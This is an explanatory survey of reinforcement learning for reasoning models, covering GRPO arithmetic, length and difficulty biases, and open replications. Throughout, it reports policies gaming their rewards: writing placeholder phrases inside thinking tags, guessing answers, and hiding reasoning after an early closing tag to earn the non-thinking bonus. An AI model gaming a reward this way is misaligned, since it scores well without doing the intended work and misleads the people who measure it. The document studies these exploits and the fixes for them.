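# Reward exploits and training failures in open replications of reasoning-model reinforcement learning

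## How reasoning models are trained by reinforcement learning, and what counts as an exploit

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working at length before giving an answer. One common way to train one is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, the program scores each attempt, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which learned to reason through RLVR alone, starting from a raw pretrained model with no human-written solutions to imitate.

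DeepSeek published the finished model and described the method but, as Xie, Gao and colleagues noted in *Logic-RL* (2025), did not release the training code or data. Over the following months, universities and companies reproduced the method openly, and many of them published what went wrong. Some models satisfied the formatting rules without doing any reasoning. In other runs, wrong answers kept getting longer, the length limit cut responses off before the end, or the model came to give almost the same response every time. Only some of these failures are reward hacking, though people often use the term for all of them. The difference matters because a better reward won't fix a fault in the update formula.

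### One question through one training step

The model being trained is usually called the policy. It assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. A competition problem from *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) can illustrate what training does to the policy. The problem defines S_n as the smallest possible value of a certain sum of n square roots, and asks for the only n that makes S_n a whole number. The answer is 12. The question goes into a fixed template that instructs the policy to reason inside one pair of tags and then answer inside another, without any advice on how to reason.

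The policy now answers the question many times. Each attempt is a rollout, and the rollouts for one question form a group. DeepSeek sampled 16 rollouts per question, drawing each token at random in proportion to the policy's own probabilities. It limited each rollout to 32,768 tokens and doubled that limit after step 8,200. A rollout that reaches the limit is cut off, and the truncated response usually lacks a final answer.

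A program called the verifier then scores the rollouts. For mathematics, its accuracy reward is 1 if the final answer matches the reference answer and 0 otherwise; for programming problems, it runs the code against test cases. A rollout gets a separate format reward for putting its reasoning inside the right tags. DeepSeek adds the two rewards with equal weight, and neither depends on the quality of the reasoning. If the format reward is also either 0 or 1 and the reference answer is 12, a correctly tagged rollout that answers 17 gets half the reward of one that answers 12.

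The update uses each rollout's advantage rather than its raw score. The advantage is the rollout's reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation, so it measures how much better or worse the rollout did than the others in its group. Suppose one rollout in a group of four finds 12 and the other three do not, so the accuracy rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. The correct rollout gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. If all four had also earned a format point, the rewards would be 2, 1, 1, 1 and the advantages would be the same, because subtracting the mean removes any bonus that every rollout receives.

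This arithmetic gives rare successes a large weight. If only one of 16 rollouts is correct, it gets an advantage of +3.87, while each of the others gets −0.26. When every rollout in a group scores the same, all the advantages are zero and the question provides no training signal in that step.

The update then adjusts the policy's parameters to make the tokens of the correct rollout more probable and the tokens of the wrong ones less probable. Every token in a rollout has the same advantage, so if one of the three wrong rollouts was sound until an arithmetic slip on the last line, the update makes its sound lines less probable too. The policy then samples new rollouts, and the cycle repeats.

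DeepSeek generates 8,192 rollouts at a time, splits them into 16 batches of 512, and makes one update per batch. It counts each update as a step, so its 10,400 steps amount to 650 rounds of sampling. Other groups count a whole round as one step, and the number of rollouts per step also varies. *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports beating a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek run in a tenth of the steps, but each of its steps uses 8,192 rollouts where DeepSeek's uses 512, so it used about 1.6 times as many rollouts in total.

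With this procedure, DeepSeek raised its model's accuracy on AIME 2024, an American high-school mathematics competition, from 15.6% to 77.9%. The average response also grew steadily longer, and longer responses became one of the signs that replicators looked for in their own runs.

### The objective, term by term

The algorithm behind these updates is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek's researchers had introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) as a cheaper relative of an older method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). PPO normally trains a second network, the value model, to predict from a half-finished response what reward will follow. That network is often about as large as the policy itself. It also has a hard job when the policy may revise on page five what it wrote on page one, as DeepSeek points out. GRPO drops the value model and uses the group average as its baseline.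 In the per-token form that most open groups started from, training maximises

$$
J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{L_i}\sum_{t=1}^{L_i}\Big(\min\big(r_{i,t}A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(r_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)-\beta D_{i,t}\Big)\right]
$$

with the following terms:

- θ stands for the policy's parameters, and 𝔼 for an average over questions and over the groups of rollouts sampled for them.
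- G is the number of rollouts in the group, and L_i is the length of the i-th rollout in tokens. Dividing by L_i looks like housekeeping but turned out to be a fault.
- r_{i,t} is the probability that the current policy gives to token t of rollout i, divided by the probability that the same token had when the rollout was sampled.
- A_i is the advantage, here +1.73 or −0.58.
- ε sets how far r_{i,t} may move from 1 before clipping applies.
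- D_{i,t} is the KL penalty on that token, and β is its weight.

Clipping limits how far one round of updates can change a token's probability. When the advantage is positive and the ratio exceeds 1 + ε, the clipped term is constant, so the token stops contributing to the update. The same happens below 1 − ε when the advantage is negative. The limit mainly restricts unlikely tokens, as an example in *DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, shows. With the usual ε of 0.2, a token that starts at a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 before clipping takes effect. For a token that starts at 0.9, the limit would be 1.08, and since a probability can't exceed 1, clipping never restricts its increase.

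How much clipping matters depends on how many updates a group makes from each round of samples. In the first update, the current policy is still the one that produced the rollouts, so every ratio equals 1 and clipping has no effect. DeepSeek makes 16 updates per round, and clipping takes effect in the later ones. Hu and colleagues make only one policy update per round, so their clip has almost no effect. In the first reinforcement learning stage of R1 (the more polished successor to R1-Zero), DeepSeek set ε to 10, which lets a token become eleven times as likely. DeepSeek reports that low values cut off the gradient for many tokens and that high values can make training unstable.

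Entropy measures how spread out the policy's next-token probabilities are. It is high when many tokens have substantial probability and near zero when one token has almost all of it. A low-entropy policy produces nearly identical rollouts, which hinders training under GRPO because the advantages come entirely from reward differences between rollouts in the same group.

The KL penalty penalizes the policy, the model being trained, for drifting from a fixed reference copy. The penalty is zero where the two models agree on a token and grows as their probabilities diverge. DeepSeek gave it a small weight, 0.001, and replaced the reference copy with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the policy could still move far from its starting point.

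### Why a program does the scoring

Much of the earlier work on language models used a learned reward model, a second network that predicts which responses people would prefer. DeepSeek says it decided against one for reasoning tasks because the model being trained learns to exploit it during large-scale training, and because retraining the reward model would take a lot of computing and complicate the pipeline. *DeepSeek-R1* defines reward hacking as exploiting flaws or biases in the reward function to score highly without serving the intent behind it.

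DeepSeek saw this happen when it did use a learned reward, for helpfulness, in the later training of R1. Its plot shows the reward rising while the model's performance on Codeforces, a programming contest site, falls. This is modest evidence, because the plot doesn't show how the policy earned the higher reward, and coding performance can also fall when training concentrates on something else. To limit the problem, DeepSeek used preference rewards only in the last 400 of that stage's 1,700 steps.

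The open groups concluded that a rule would be much harder to game. Hu and colleagues went furthest. They removed even the format reward, gave a reward of 1 for a matching answer and 0 otherwise, and argued that this minimal design "leaves no room for potential reward hacking". They also excluded proofs and multiple-choice questions, which their rule could not grade reliably. The *DAPO* team rewrote problems so that every answer was an integer, which makes parsing errors less likely. Xie and colleagues chose logic puzzles with a single provable solution and describe their final reward as "nearly unhackable", though they reached it by patching the rules each time the policy exploited an earlier version.

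*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives a more theoretical argument for dropping the KL penalty. It argues that a learned reward model is accurate only on text like its training data, and that the penalty helps to keep the policy close to such text. A rule-based reward doesn't have this limit, so the penalty isn't needed. In *Scaling Up RL* (2025), NVIDIA's researchers trained a small model for an unusually long time. They agree that verifiable rewards avoid the weaknesses of learned ones, but they keep the penalty because they find that it stabilises training and sustains entropy when the starting model can already reason. They also credit it with reducing overfitting to "spurious reward signals", a precaution that would be unnecessary if verifiable rewards left no room for gaming.

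A rule-based reward is a fixed program, so it cannot learn to favor flattery or padding. But it scores the string in the answer slot, while the designers care about the reasoning that produced that string. Each extra rule about tags or layout adds another string to score.

### The open replications

The first wave of replications started mostly from base models, which have only been pretrained. The early projects listed in *How Difficulty-Aware Staged Reinforcement Learning Enhances LLMs' Reasoning Capabilities* (2025) include TinyZero, a low-cost replication from UC Berkeley, and the SimpleRL project at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, which produced SimpleRL-Zero. The SimpleRL group followed up with *SimpleRL-Zoo* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which applies one recipe to ten base models from several families. Open-Reasoner-Zero came from StepFun and Tsinghua, and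 Logic-RL from a team led from Microsoft Research Asia. The *DAPO* team released a full training system after its plain GRPO run reached only 30 points on AIME, where DeepSeek reported 47 from the same base model; the team suspected that DeepSeek's paper had left out critical details. Liu and colleagues, at Sea AI Lab and two Singapore universities, examined the GRPO formula and proposed a corrected version, Dr. GRPO.

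A second wave of projects applied longer training to models that could already reason, usually because they had learned to imitate DeepSeek-R1's outputs. An early one, DeepScaleR (February 2025), trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model under a length limit that rose in stages. Skywork AI followed with models for mathematics and code, which He, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe in the *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report*. NVIDIA's prolonged run came next. Late in the year, He, Qu and colleagues (2025) returned to a simpler recipe in *JustRL*. They criticize the many papers that cite instability as the reason for a new technique and then test it on an already complicated baseline, so that nobody can tell whether it fixes a basic problem or one that an earlier fix created. Their runs, with a single stage and constant settings, improved smoothly for thousands of steps.

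The recipes differ in ways that affect which failures are possible. For example, a model can exploit a format reward only if the recipe includes one, and the survey *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) shows that only some replications use one.

| Run | Starting policy | Algorithm | What the reward scores | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero, in *DeepSeek-R1* | base model | GRPO | answer and format | yes |
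| Open-Reasoner-Zero, by Hu and colleagues | base models | PPO | answer | no |
| Logic-RL, by Xie and colleagues | instruction-tuned model | REINFORCE++, a method without a value model | answer and format | yes |
| *DAPO* | base model | modified GRPO | answer and excess length | no |
| Dr. GRPO, by Liu and colleagues | base model | GRPO without two of its divisions | answer | no |
| Skywork-OR1, by He and colleagues | reasoning models | modified GRPO | answer | no |
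| NVIDIA's run, in *Scaling Up RL* | reasoning model | GRPO with changes from *DAPO* | answer; later also a proper ending | yes, with resets |
| JustRL, by He and colleagues | reasoning models | GRPO with a looser upper clip | answer | no |

### Four kinds of failure and how to tell them apart

Average reward and average length, the curves that groups publish most often, are not enough to identify what went wrong. Rising length is the clearest example because it can have several causes. It may reflect more careful reasoning, as DeepSeek believed, but Liu and colleagues trace part of it to the GRPO formula. Zeng and colleagues found that one of their ten models, Mistral-7B, was producing mixed-language gibberish until it hit the length limit. Distinguishing these causes requires a test that changes only one part of the training process.

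A reward exploit is behaviour that earns more measured reward without doing what the designers meant the reward to measure. To test for one, the designers read the high-scoring rollouts and decide whether they would still want to reward them. If not, they can tighten the rule and rescore the rollouts, and the behaviour should then lose its advantage and fade with further training. In a clear example from Xie and colleagues, the policy filled the reasoning section with stock phrases such as "thinking process here" and went straight to an answer. A wrong answer that the verifier accepts is also an exploit once the policy learns to produce it. A right answer marked wrong is a defect in the verifier, but the policy can't exploit it.

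A bias in the update rule can spread unwanted behaviour even when the verifier scores every rollout correctly, because of how the formula weighs the scores. Researchers can detect this bias by changing the formula while keeping the rewards the same. When Liu and colleagues removed two divisions from GRPO, one by response length and one by standard deviation, wrong answers stopped getting progressively longer. The earlier growth in length was not a reward exploit, because long and short wrong answers both scored 0.

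Side effects of the length limit arise because a truncated response normally scores 0 for want of a final answer, however good the reasoning up to that point. Here one can let the same rollouts run on past the limit, or leave them out of the update, and see whether the scores or the course of training change. The effect can be large: about 40% of responses in one Skywork run were truncated at the start. (Confusingly, both the Skywork report and Zeng and colleagues call this share the "clip ratio", though it has nothing to do with clipping; truncation rate is the safer name.)

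Loss of exploration is harder to identify. As entropy falls, the rollouts in a group become nearly alike, and more groups have identical scores throughout, which leaves less signal for the update. A policy that has mastered its training questions also produces groups with identical scores. The two cases differ in whether progress stops while questions remain unsolved, and whether a change that only adds variety restores it. At Skywork, He and colleagues tested such a change by comparing sampling temperatures. At 0.6, entropy began very low or dropped to near zero within about 100 steps, and learning slowed and then stalled. At 1.0, with the same rewards, the policy learned faster and kept more room to improve.

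Only the exploit is reward hacking in the strict sense, but researchers sometimes use the term more loosely. To avoid unfairly penalizing the policy for truncated responses, the Skywork team left them out of the advantage calculation and gave them an advantage of zero. Accuracy among finished responses rose, but so did the truncation rate, and overall accuracy fell. The team says this "appears to be a form of reward hacking", but it doesn't meet the strict definition, because the measured reward, overall accuracy, went down. More likely, the masking had removed the penalty for a response that was heading for a wrong answer and ran past the length limit. On this reading, the failure came from the team's fix for the length limit, which had changed the update rule the policy was following.

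## Gaming the rules for tags and answer format

A program usually computes the format reward by pattern matching. It checks that the response contains text between thinking tags, followed by an answer in its own tags. In the simplest version, any characters between the thinking tags count, so one word earns the same format reward as a page of algebra. *DeepSeek-R1* justifies the rule as making the thought process easier to identify and analyse.

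Policies learn the format well before they get much better at solving problems. The tags are the same few tokens for every question, so an update on any question reinforces their use, while each problem needs its own reasoning. The format reward also applies to questions that the policy can't solve. Suppose four rollouts fail on a hard problem, but two use the tags correctly. The accuracy rewards are all 0 and would produce no update by themselves. With the format rewards added, the totals are 1, 1, 0, 0 and the advantages are +1, +1, −1, −1, so the policy learns only about format from that group.

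### Seven behaviours in Logic-RL

Xie and colleagues published an unusually detailed list of format gaming. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on knights-and-knaves puzzles, in which each character either always tells the truth or always lies, and the solver has to work out who is which. Their training set held fewer than 5,000 puzzles with three to seven characters, and the run lasted 3,600 steps with a batch size of only 8. Under their early rules they kept seeing these behaviours:

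- The policy skipped the thinking section and answered directly.
- It put its reasoning inside the answer tags.
- It guessed repeatedly without proper reasoning.
- It added irrelevant nonsense to the answer.
- It arranged a correct answer in a way that the program couldn't extract.
- It gave an answer and then went back to thinking, because it had not reasoned enough the first time.
- It repeated the question, or wrote stock phrases, in place of reasoning.

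Only some of these behaviors are reward hacking, though Xie and colleagues use the term for all of them. A correct answer that the program can't extract loses reward, so it is a formatting error that ordinary training should remove. The stock phrases are an exploit because a response that uses them gets the full format reward from a loose pattern match and can still earn the answer reward.

They date the behaviours only to their "early imperfect rule design" and give no training step, so it is unclear whether the behaviours appeared within a few updates or after hundreds. They also don't count how often each one occurred.

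The tightened rules required each tag to appear exactly once and in the right order, so a response failed if it omitted the thinking section or returned to thinking after the answer. The conclusion had to be readable and extractable. The thinking section also had to contain genuine reasoning, but the paper's definition of the reward includes no test for that, and pattern matching alone can't provide one. The paper also recommends ending the prompt with the opening thinking tag, so that the response begins inside the thinking section and the model has one fewer tag to produce.

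The final reward is the sum of a format score, which is +1 or −1, and an answer score. The answer score is +2 for a full match, −1.5 for a mismatch, and −2 for a missing or unreadable answer.

| Response | Format | Answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good format, correct answer | +1 | +2 | +3 |
| Good format, wrong answer | +1 | −1.5 | −0.5 |
| Good format, unreadable answer | +1 | −2 | −1 |
| Bad format, correct answer | −1 | −2 | −3 |

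The total in the last row depends on how one reads the method. Xie and colleagues say that the program checks the answer once the format has passed, which implies that a correct answer in a badly formatted response counts as missing. On that reading, a well-formatted wrong answer scores 2.5 points more than a correct solution with a misplaced tag. If the program scored the answer despite the bad format, the total in the last row would be +1.

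Among well-formatted responses, though, these scores favour reasoning over guessing. A response that is correct with probability p averages 3.5p − 0.5. A puzzle with three characters has eight possible answers, so a blind guess averages about −0.06. With seven characters there are 128 possible answers and a blind guess averages about −0.47, while a policy that solves 90% of the puzzles averages 2.65. Much of the protection against guessing therefore comes from the number of possible answers, since a blind guess on a yes-or-no question would average +1.25 under the same scores.

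The phrase "nearly unhackable" is reasonable for this model on these puzzles. The trained model solved 67% of puzzles with eight characters, which was more characters than it had seen in training, while the starting model solved 1%. It also improved on the AIME and AMC mathematics competitions. A policy that had only learned to fill tags could not have done that, so whatever gaming remained did not take over the run. But the rules cover the tricks that the team happened to notice, and the team reports no deliberate attempt to break the final version. The results also give little evidence about other tasks, or even other starting models. Qwen2.5-Math-7B kept writing blocks of Python code that conflicted with the format, and neither removing the system prompt nor penalising particular markdown styles fully solved the problem.

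Later recipes have added more rules. *Language as a Latent Variable for Reasoning Optimization* (2026) gives the format reward only if the thinking section has at least 100 characters, to prevent the policy from writing a few words and going straight to the answer. This stops the shortest placeholders, but 100 characters is only a sentence or two, so a copy of the question would often be long enough to pass.

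The problem also occurs in large models. In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) applied the R1-Zero approach to a model with a trillion parameters and tested their design choices on a smaller one with 104 billion. Under a loose format rule, the smaller model kept producing garbled text after its answer. Its responses grew without limit, and the reward did not improve. A stricter rule about the closing tag made the responses stop properly. The loose rule failed to penalise the extra text, but the text earned no reward, so it was not an exploit in the strict sense.

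### What happens without a format reward

Strict format rules can harm training, an effect not seen in the Logic-RL results. Zeng and colleagues compared a reward for correct answers alone with one that also gave −1 to any response that broke the format, for example by leaving the final answer outside a LaTeX box. With the penalty, Llama-3.1-8B, which followed the format poorly at first, soon produced much longer responses with no gain in accuracy, and its training collapsed. Qwen2.5-7B followed the format from the start, but its accuracy later fell and its reasoning became much shorter.

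Such a penalty can favor wrong answers over correct ones. Suppose one rollout in a group of four gives the right answer unboxed, and the other three give wrong answers in boxes. If a boxed wrong answer scores 0, the rewards are −1, 0, 0, 0. The correct rollout gets an advantage of −1.73 and each wrong one gets +0.58, whereas a reward for accuracy would give the same values with opposite signs. Zeng and colleagues say the penalty reduces exploration, because it falls on many correct attempts by a model that hasn't yet learned the format. They dropped the format reward from their standard recipe. They also simplified the prompt for their weaker models, since complex instructions often made training unstable.

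Hu and colleagues also removed the format reward, but their program reads the answer only from between the answer tags, so a correct answer anywhere else scores 0. The policy learned the layout early in training from the answer reward alone. A correctly formatted wrong answer also scores 0, so the placeholder trick no longer earns a guaranteed point.

This simplification works only if the model already produces the tags fairly often. Hu and colleagues were surprised to find that, with their prompt, even a base model was highly likely to produce them. If a model almost never used the tags, nearly every rollout would score 0 and the policy would have little to learn from.

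The success of such severe penalties for Xie and colleagues is harder to explain. Part of the reason is that Qwen models were already familiar with the format. They follow instructions well even before fine-tuning, and the base and instruction-tuned versions that Xie and colleagues compared trained almost identically. This explanation is consistent with Llama's collapse, but it doesn't account for the late decline of Qwen2.5-7B under the milder penalty that Zeng and colleagues used. The two projects differ in task, algorithm and prompt, and neither tested the other's reward.

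### Rewarding the format and nothing else

Removing the accuracy reward shows more directly what a format reward does. In one small open testbed, a Qwen model with half a billion parameters trained on 100 grade-school arithmetic problems and earned reward only for putting an answer inside the right tags. The share of responses that did so rose from 0.438 to 1.000. Accuracy, judged by the last number in each response, fell from 0.228 to 0.025.

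Accuracy had already fallen to 0.060 by step 20, while compliance was still climbing towards 0.968, so most of the damage came while the policy was learning the format. Once every rollout complies, all the advantages are zero and nothing protects accuracy, but that happens too late to explain most of the drop. The easiest compliant responses to learn were probably ones with little or no working. The limit of 512 tokens may have contributed, since a long solution risked truncation before it reached the answer tag.

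A second run combined the two rewards, with a weight of 0.7 on accuracy and 0.3 on format. Compliance rose from 0.390 to 0.838 and accuracy from 0.258 to 0.325. Each run used a single random seed, so the size of these changes is uncertain, but a fall of nearly nine tenths is hard to attribute to noise.

In *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length*, Xin, Liu and colleagues (2025) got almost the opposite result. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a larger model with extensive mathematical pretraining, and rewarded any response that contained valid mathematics in a LaTeX box, whether or not the answer was right. An empty box or a broken expression scored 0. For about 15 steps, accuracy rose as fast as in a comparison run that rewarded correct answers. The format-only run made roughly 85% of its total improvement in this early phase, then barely improved through step 100. Overall, its average over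 three benchmarks rose from 36.6% to 51.6%, compared with 53.0% for the comparison run.

To get past the plateau, Xin and colleagues added a length reward that peaks at half the maximum length and falls to −1 at the limit. A badly formatted response can never earn a positive total. This raised the average score to 56.8%, above that of the run that had seen the correct answers. The margin may not mean much, because one of the three benchmarks, AIME, has only 30 problems, and the two runs differed by two problems on it.

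Length rewards are also easy to game. When Xin and colleagues tried an earlier design, which adds a bonus proportional to length on top of the correctness reward, the truncation rate reached 52.9% by step 54. Their own version kept repetition low on average, but in one of their examples the policy keeps repeating the same failed derivation, and they acknowledge that such repetition may exploit the length reward.

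The two format-only experiments differ because every compliant response earns the same reward, so the effect on accuracy depends on what the starting model's compliant responses are like. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B already complied 87.3% of the time and answered 61.7% correctly, so a compliant response was usually a worked solution with its result in a box. Making such responses more common also raised accuracy. The half-billion-parameter model complied less than half the time and was right less than a quarter of the time, which left far more room for training to shift it towards responses that had the tags but no worked solution.

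Xin and colleagues offer a similar explanation and expect little benefit for a weak base model. They also found that training barely increased the share of problems the model could solve in 64 attempts. On MATH500, the untrained model solved 94.0%, and the three trained versions solved between 94.0% and 94.4%. The experiments also differ in more than model size. Xin and colleagues allowed 3,072 tokens per response, kept a small KL penalty and checked the contents of the box, and nobody has varied these one at a time.

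### Thinking after the thinking tag closes

By 2026 the tags were also used to identify whether a hybrid reasoning model had thought before answering, and this led to a new exploit. Such a model chooses for each question whether to think at length or answer at once. Some developers give a larger reward for a correct answer without thinking, to encourage short answers to easy questions. *Thinking-Based Non-Thinking* (Gan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined what happens when a program identifies the mode from the tags alone.

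In their setup, the prompt already contains the opening thinking tag. If the policy writes the closing tag first, the thinking section is empty and the program classifies the response as non-thinking. A correct answer then earns 2 instead of 1, and a wrong one earns −1 instead of 0. The policy can exploit this by closing the section immediately and then reasoning at length anyway. In one example, an earlier hybrid model called AutoThink starts its response with the closing tag, keeps reasoning with words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", writes the closing tag again and then gives the correct answer, 204.

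Training spreads this exploit because it earns a higher reward than correct tagging. Suppose four correct rollouts reason at the same length, but two of them put the closing tag first. Those two each get a reward of 2 and an advantage of +1, while the other two get a reward of 1 and an advantage of −1. The update therefore makes the correctly tagged rollouts less likely, though they contain the same reasoning and reach the same answer.

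Gan and colleagues measured the exploit by searching the responses labelled non-thinking for words such as "Wait". In a run with this simple reward, the words appeared in 3.9% of those responses at step 100, 17.9% at step 300 and 94.2% at step 500, so someone checking only at step 100 would have seen little wrong. An early AutoThink checkpoint with no defence against the exploit averaged 10,845 tokens on AIME 2024 in its supposed non-thinking mode and 11,976 in its thinking mode.

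A fixed length limit for non-thinking responses helps only a little, because a limit high enough to allow legitimate solutions to hard problems also allows hidden reasoning on easy ones. Gan and colleagues set the limit separately for each question, at twice the average length of the written solution that follows the thinking section in rollouts that do think. If no rollout for the question used the thinking mode, the limit is 1,000 tokens. Any non-thinking response over the limit scores −2, even if its answer is correct.

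With this rule, the telltale words appeared in 0%, 7.2% and 5.1% of non-thinking responses at the same three steps. Across five benchmarks, the trained model used less than half as many tokens as its starting model, and accuracy rose from 37.0% to 41.0%. A search for particular words would miss reasoning that avoids them, but the response lengths also suggest little hidden reasoning, since non-thinking responses on AIME 2024 averaged 995 tokens. But the model chose the non-thinking mode on those problems only 1.7% of the time, so the rule worked partly by making the mode rare where hidden reasoning would help most. Another hybrid model, Thinkless, showed even less hidden reasoning, but it first needed supervised training on about two million examples.

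### Better formatting that looks like better reasoning

A policy can also gain accuracy without exploiting anything, by learning to put its answer where the grading program checks for it. Readers may then mistake the higher score for better reasoning.

In *Scaling Up RL*, NVIDIA's starting model did badly on a collection of logic puzzles, even on simple algebra and arithmetic. The researchers found that it consistently put its answers in a LaTeX box, although the instructions asked for answer tags. After training it scored highly on these easy puzzles, and the researchers concluded that formatting "is relatively easy to learn". They report a gain of 54.8% on logic puzzles, by far the largest of their five subject areas. Some of that gain must come from the change of markers, and rescoring the starting model's answers with a program that accepts either marker would show how much, but they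 don't report this. Formatting can't explain all of the model's improvement, since it also improved in areas where it already used the right markers. On harder puzzle types, however, such as games, it often made no meaningful progress.

The small testbed described above compared accuracy with and without the tag requirement. One of its runs rewarded correct answers only when they appeared inside the tags. Accuracy by that measure rose from 0.100 to 0.270, while the share of responses with the right tags rose from 0.417 to 0.890. When the last number in each response was counted as the answer, with or without tags, accuracy rose only from 0.265 to 0.282.

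The figures from Xin and colleagues allow a rougher version of the same check, assuming that only well-formatted answers counted as correct. Before training, 71% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's well-formatted responses were correct (61.7 out of 87.3). This rose to 73% after training with the format reward alone and to 78% after training with the accuracy reward. If the assumption holds, the format reward mostly increased the number of answers the program could read, while the accuracy reward also improved the answers.

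The choice of prompt can create an apparent gain before training begins. Liu and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Math models with different prompt templates before any reinforcement learning. The table gives the models' average accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks.

| Template | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's template, with thinking and answer tags | 7.9% | 0.0% |
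| Qwen's own mathematics template | 24.2% | 26.5% |
| No template, only the question | 33.1% | 38.2% |

Liu and colleagues suspect that Qwen's developers pretrained these models on questions joined directly to their answers, which would make a question without a template the prompt most like their training data. Llama and DeepSeek base models, by contrast, were more likely to answer the question, instead of continuing the text, when the prompt used a suitable template.

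Liu and colleagues then trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model with each template. Given suitable training questions, all three versions ended at around 40%. A team could therefore report a gain of about 32 points if it started with DeepSeek's template, but only about 7 if it started with none, for much the same final model. They conclude that the mismatched template destroys an ability that reinforcement learning then rebuilds. With that template, training on a narrow set of questions led to a lower plateau, whereas with Qwen's template the best result came from simple grade-school problems.

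Liu and colleagues' results also affect how to interpret the format-only experiment. Xin and colleagues used Qwen's template in that experiment, and training raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 50.8% to 72.6% on MATH500. Liu and colleagues measured a starting score of 50.6% with the same template, but the untrained model scored 69.0% without it.

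## Length bias in the training loss

In March 2025, Liu and colleagues removed two divisions from GRPO. One divides each rollout's loss by its length, which favours long wrong answers over short wrong ones and may explain part of the growth in R1-Zero's responses. The other divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which changes how much each question counts.

### Why long wrong answers lose less

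In the first update after sampling, when clipping has no effect, and leaving out the KL penalty, the gradient of the GRPO objective is

$$
\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{A_i}{L_i}\sum_{t=1}^{L_i}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(o_{i,t})\right]
$$

where π_θ(o_{i,t}) is the probability that the policy gives to token t of rollout i after the question and all the earlier tokens. The factor A_i / L_i sets how hard the update pushes each token up or down.

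In the earlier group of four, one rollout is correct and each of the three wrong ones has an advantage of −0.58. If one wrong answer is 500 tokens long and another is 5,000, the penalty per token is 0.58 / 500, or about 0.00116, for the short one and a tenth of that for the long one. Among correct answers, dividing by length favors the shorter ones. With an advantage of +1.73, a correct answer of 500 tokens gains 0.00346 per token and one of 5,000 tokens gains a tenth of that.

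This can affect the policy's style without any planning. Suppose the first few tokens of a response determine whether it is brief or rambling. If both kinds fail equally often, GRPO penalises the brief opening ten times as heavily, so the rambling opening becomes relatively more likely. On questions the policy usually gets right, the same arithmetic favours the brief opening.

### Why rarely solved questions count for more

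When rewards are either 0 or 1, the standard deviation of a group's rewards is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the share of correct rollouts. It is 0.5 for a question solved 8 times in 16, and 0.24 for a question solved once or 15 times in 16. Dividing by the standard deviation therefore enlarges the second question's advantages about twice as much as the first's. The effect increases with group size. One success in 64 gives a standard deviation of 0.12, which enlarges the advantages about four times as much as for a question solved half the time.

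Liu and colleagues call this a difficulty bias. They note that reinforcement learning often normalises advantages, but usually across the whole batch, so every question has the same divisor.

The half-solved question still has more influence on the update overall. Before the division, the absolute advantages in its group add up to 8, compared with 1.9 for the question solved once. After the division, the totals are 16 and 7.7, so the half-solved question's lead falls from about fourfold to about twofold. This isn't obviously harmful, since a team might want to emphasise problems at the edge of the policy's ability. But nearly mastered questions get the same emphasis, and their one failure in 16 may be only a slip.

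### Removing both divisions

The corrected algorithm, Dr. GRPO (for "GRPO Done Right"), drops both terms:

$$
J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\sum_{t=1}^{L_i}\min\big(r_{i,t}\tilde A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(r_{i,t},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,\tilde A_i\big)\right],\qquad \tilde A_i=R_i-\mathrm{mean}(R)
$$

where R_i is the reward of rollout i. The justification comes from the basic aim of the training, which is to maximise the average reward. The gradient of that average is the reward times the gradient of the response's log-probability, averaged over responses. A response's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so no division by length appears. Subtracting a baseline from the reward reduces noise without changing the average gradient.

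The group average includes the rollout's own reward, which makes the advantages smaller. In the group of four, the corrected advantages are 0.75 for the right answer and −0.25 for each wrong one. Comparing each rollout with only the other three would give 1 and −0.33. These values are larger by a factor of 4/3, which a change in the learning rate can compensate for.

The length correction changes one line of code. The program now divides the summed loss by a constant, such as the maximum response length, instead of by the number of tokens in the response.

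Liu and colleagues compared the two formulas by training Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small base model, on questions from MATH, a set of school competition problems. At first, reward and response length rose together in both runs. Once the reward gains slowed, responses kept getting longer under GRPO but stopped growing under Dr. GRPO. On five mathematics benchmarks, the model trained with Dr. GRPO gave much shorter wrong answers without losing accuracy. Because Dr. GRPO removes both divisions at once, this comparison can't separate their effects, though only the division by length involves length directly.

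They also tried Llama-3.2-3B, which is weak at mathematics, after further pretraining on mathematical text. Under GRPO, its score and response length rose together, which could have been mistaken for long reasoning emerging in Llama too. Dr. GRPO restrained the growth in length and still improved accuracy. With Dr. GRPO, a version pretrained on a mathematical web corpus went from an average of 6.0% to 14.8% over the five benchmarks.

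A drawback of Dr. GRPO is that its gradient estimates vary more than GRPO's, according to *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026), a review of these methods. The example suggests one reason. GRPO gives a 500-token wrong answer and a 5,000-token one the same total weight, while Dr. GRPO's constant divisor gives the longer one ten times as much, so a few very long rollouts can dominate a step.

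### The same division in PPO code

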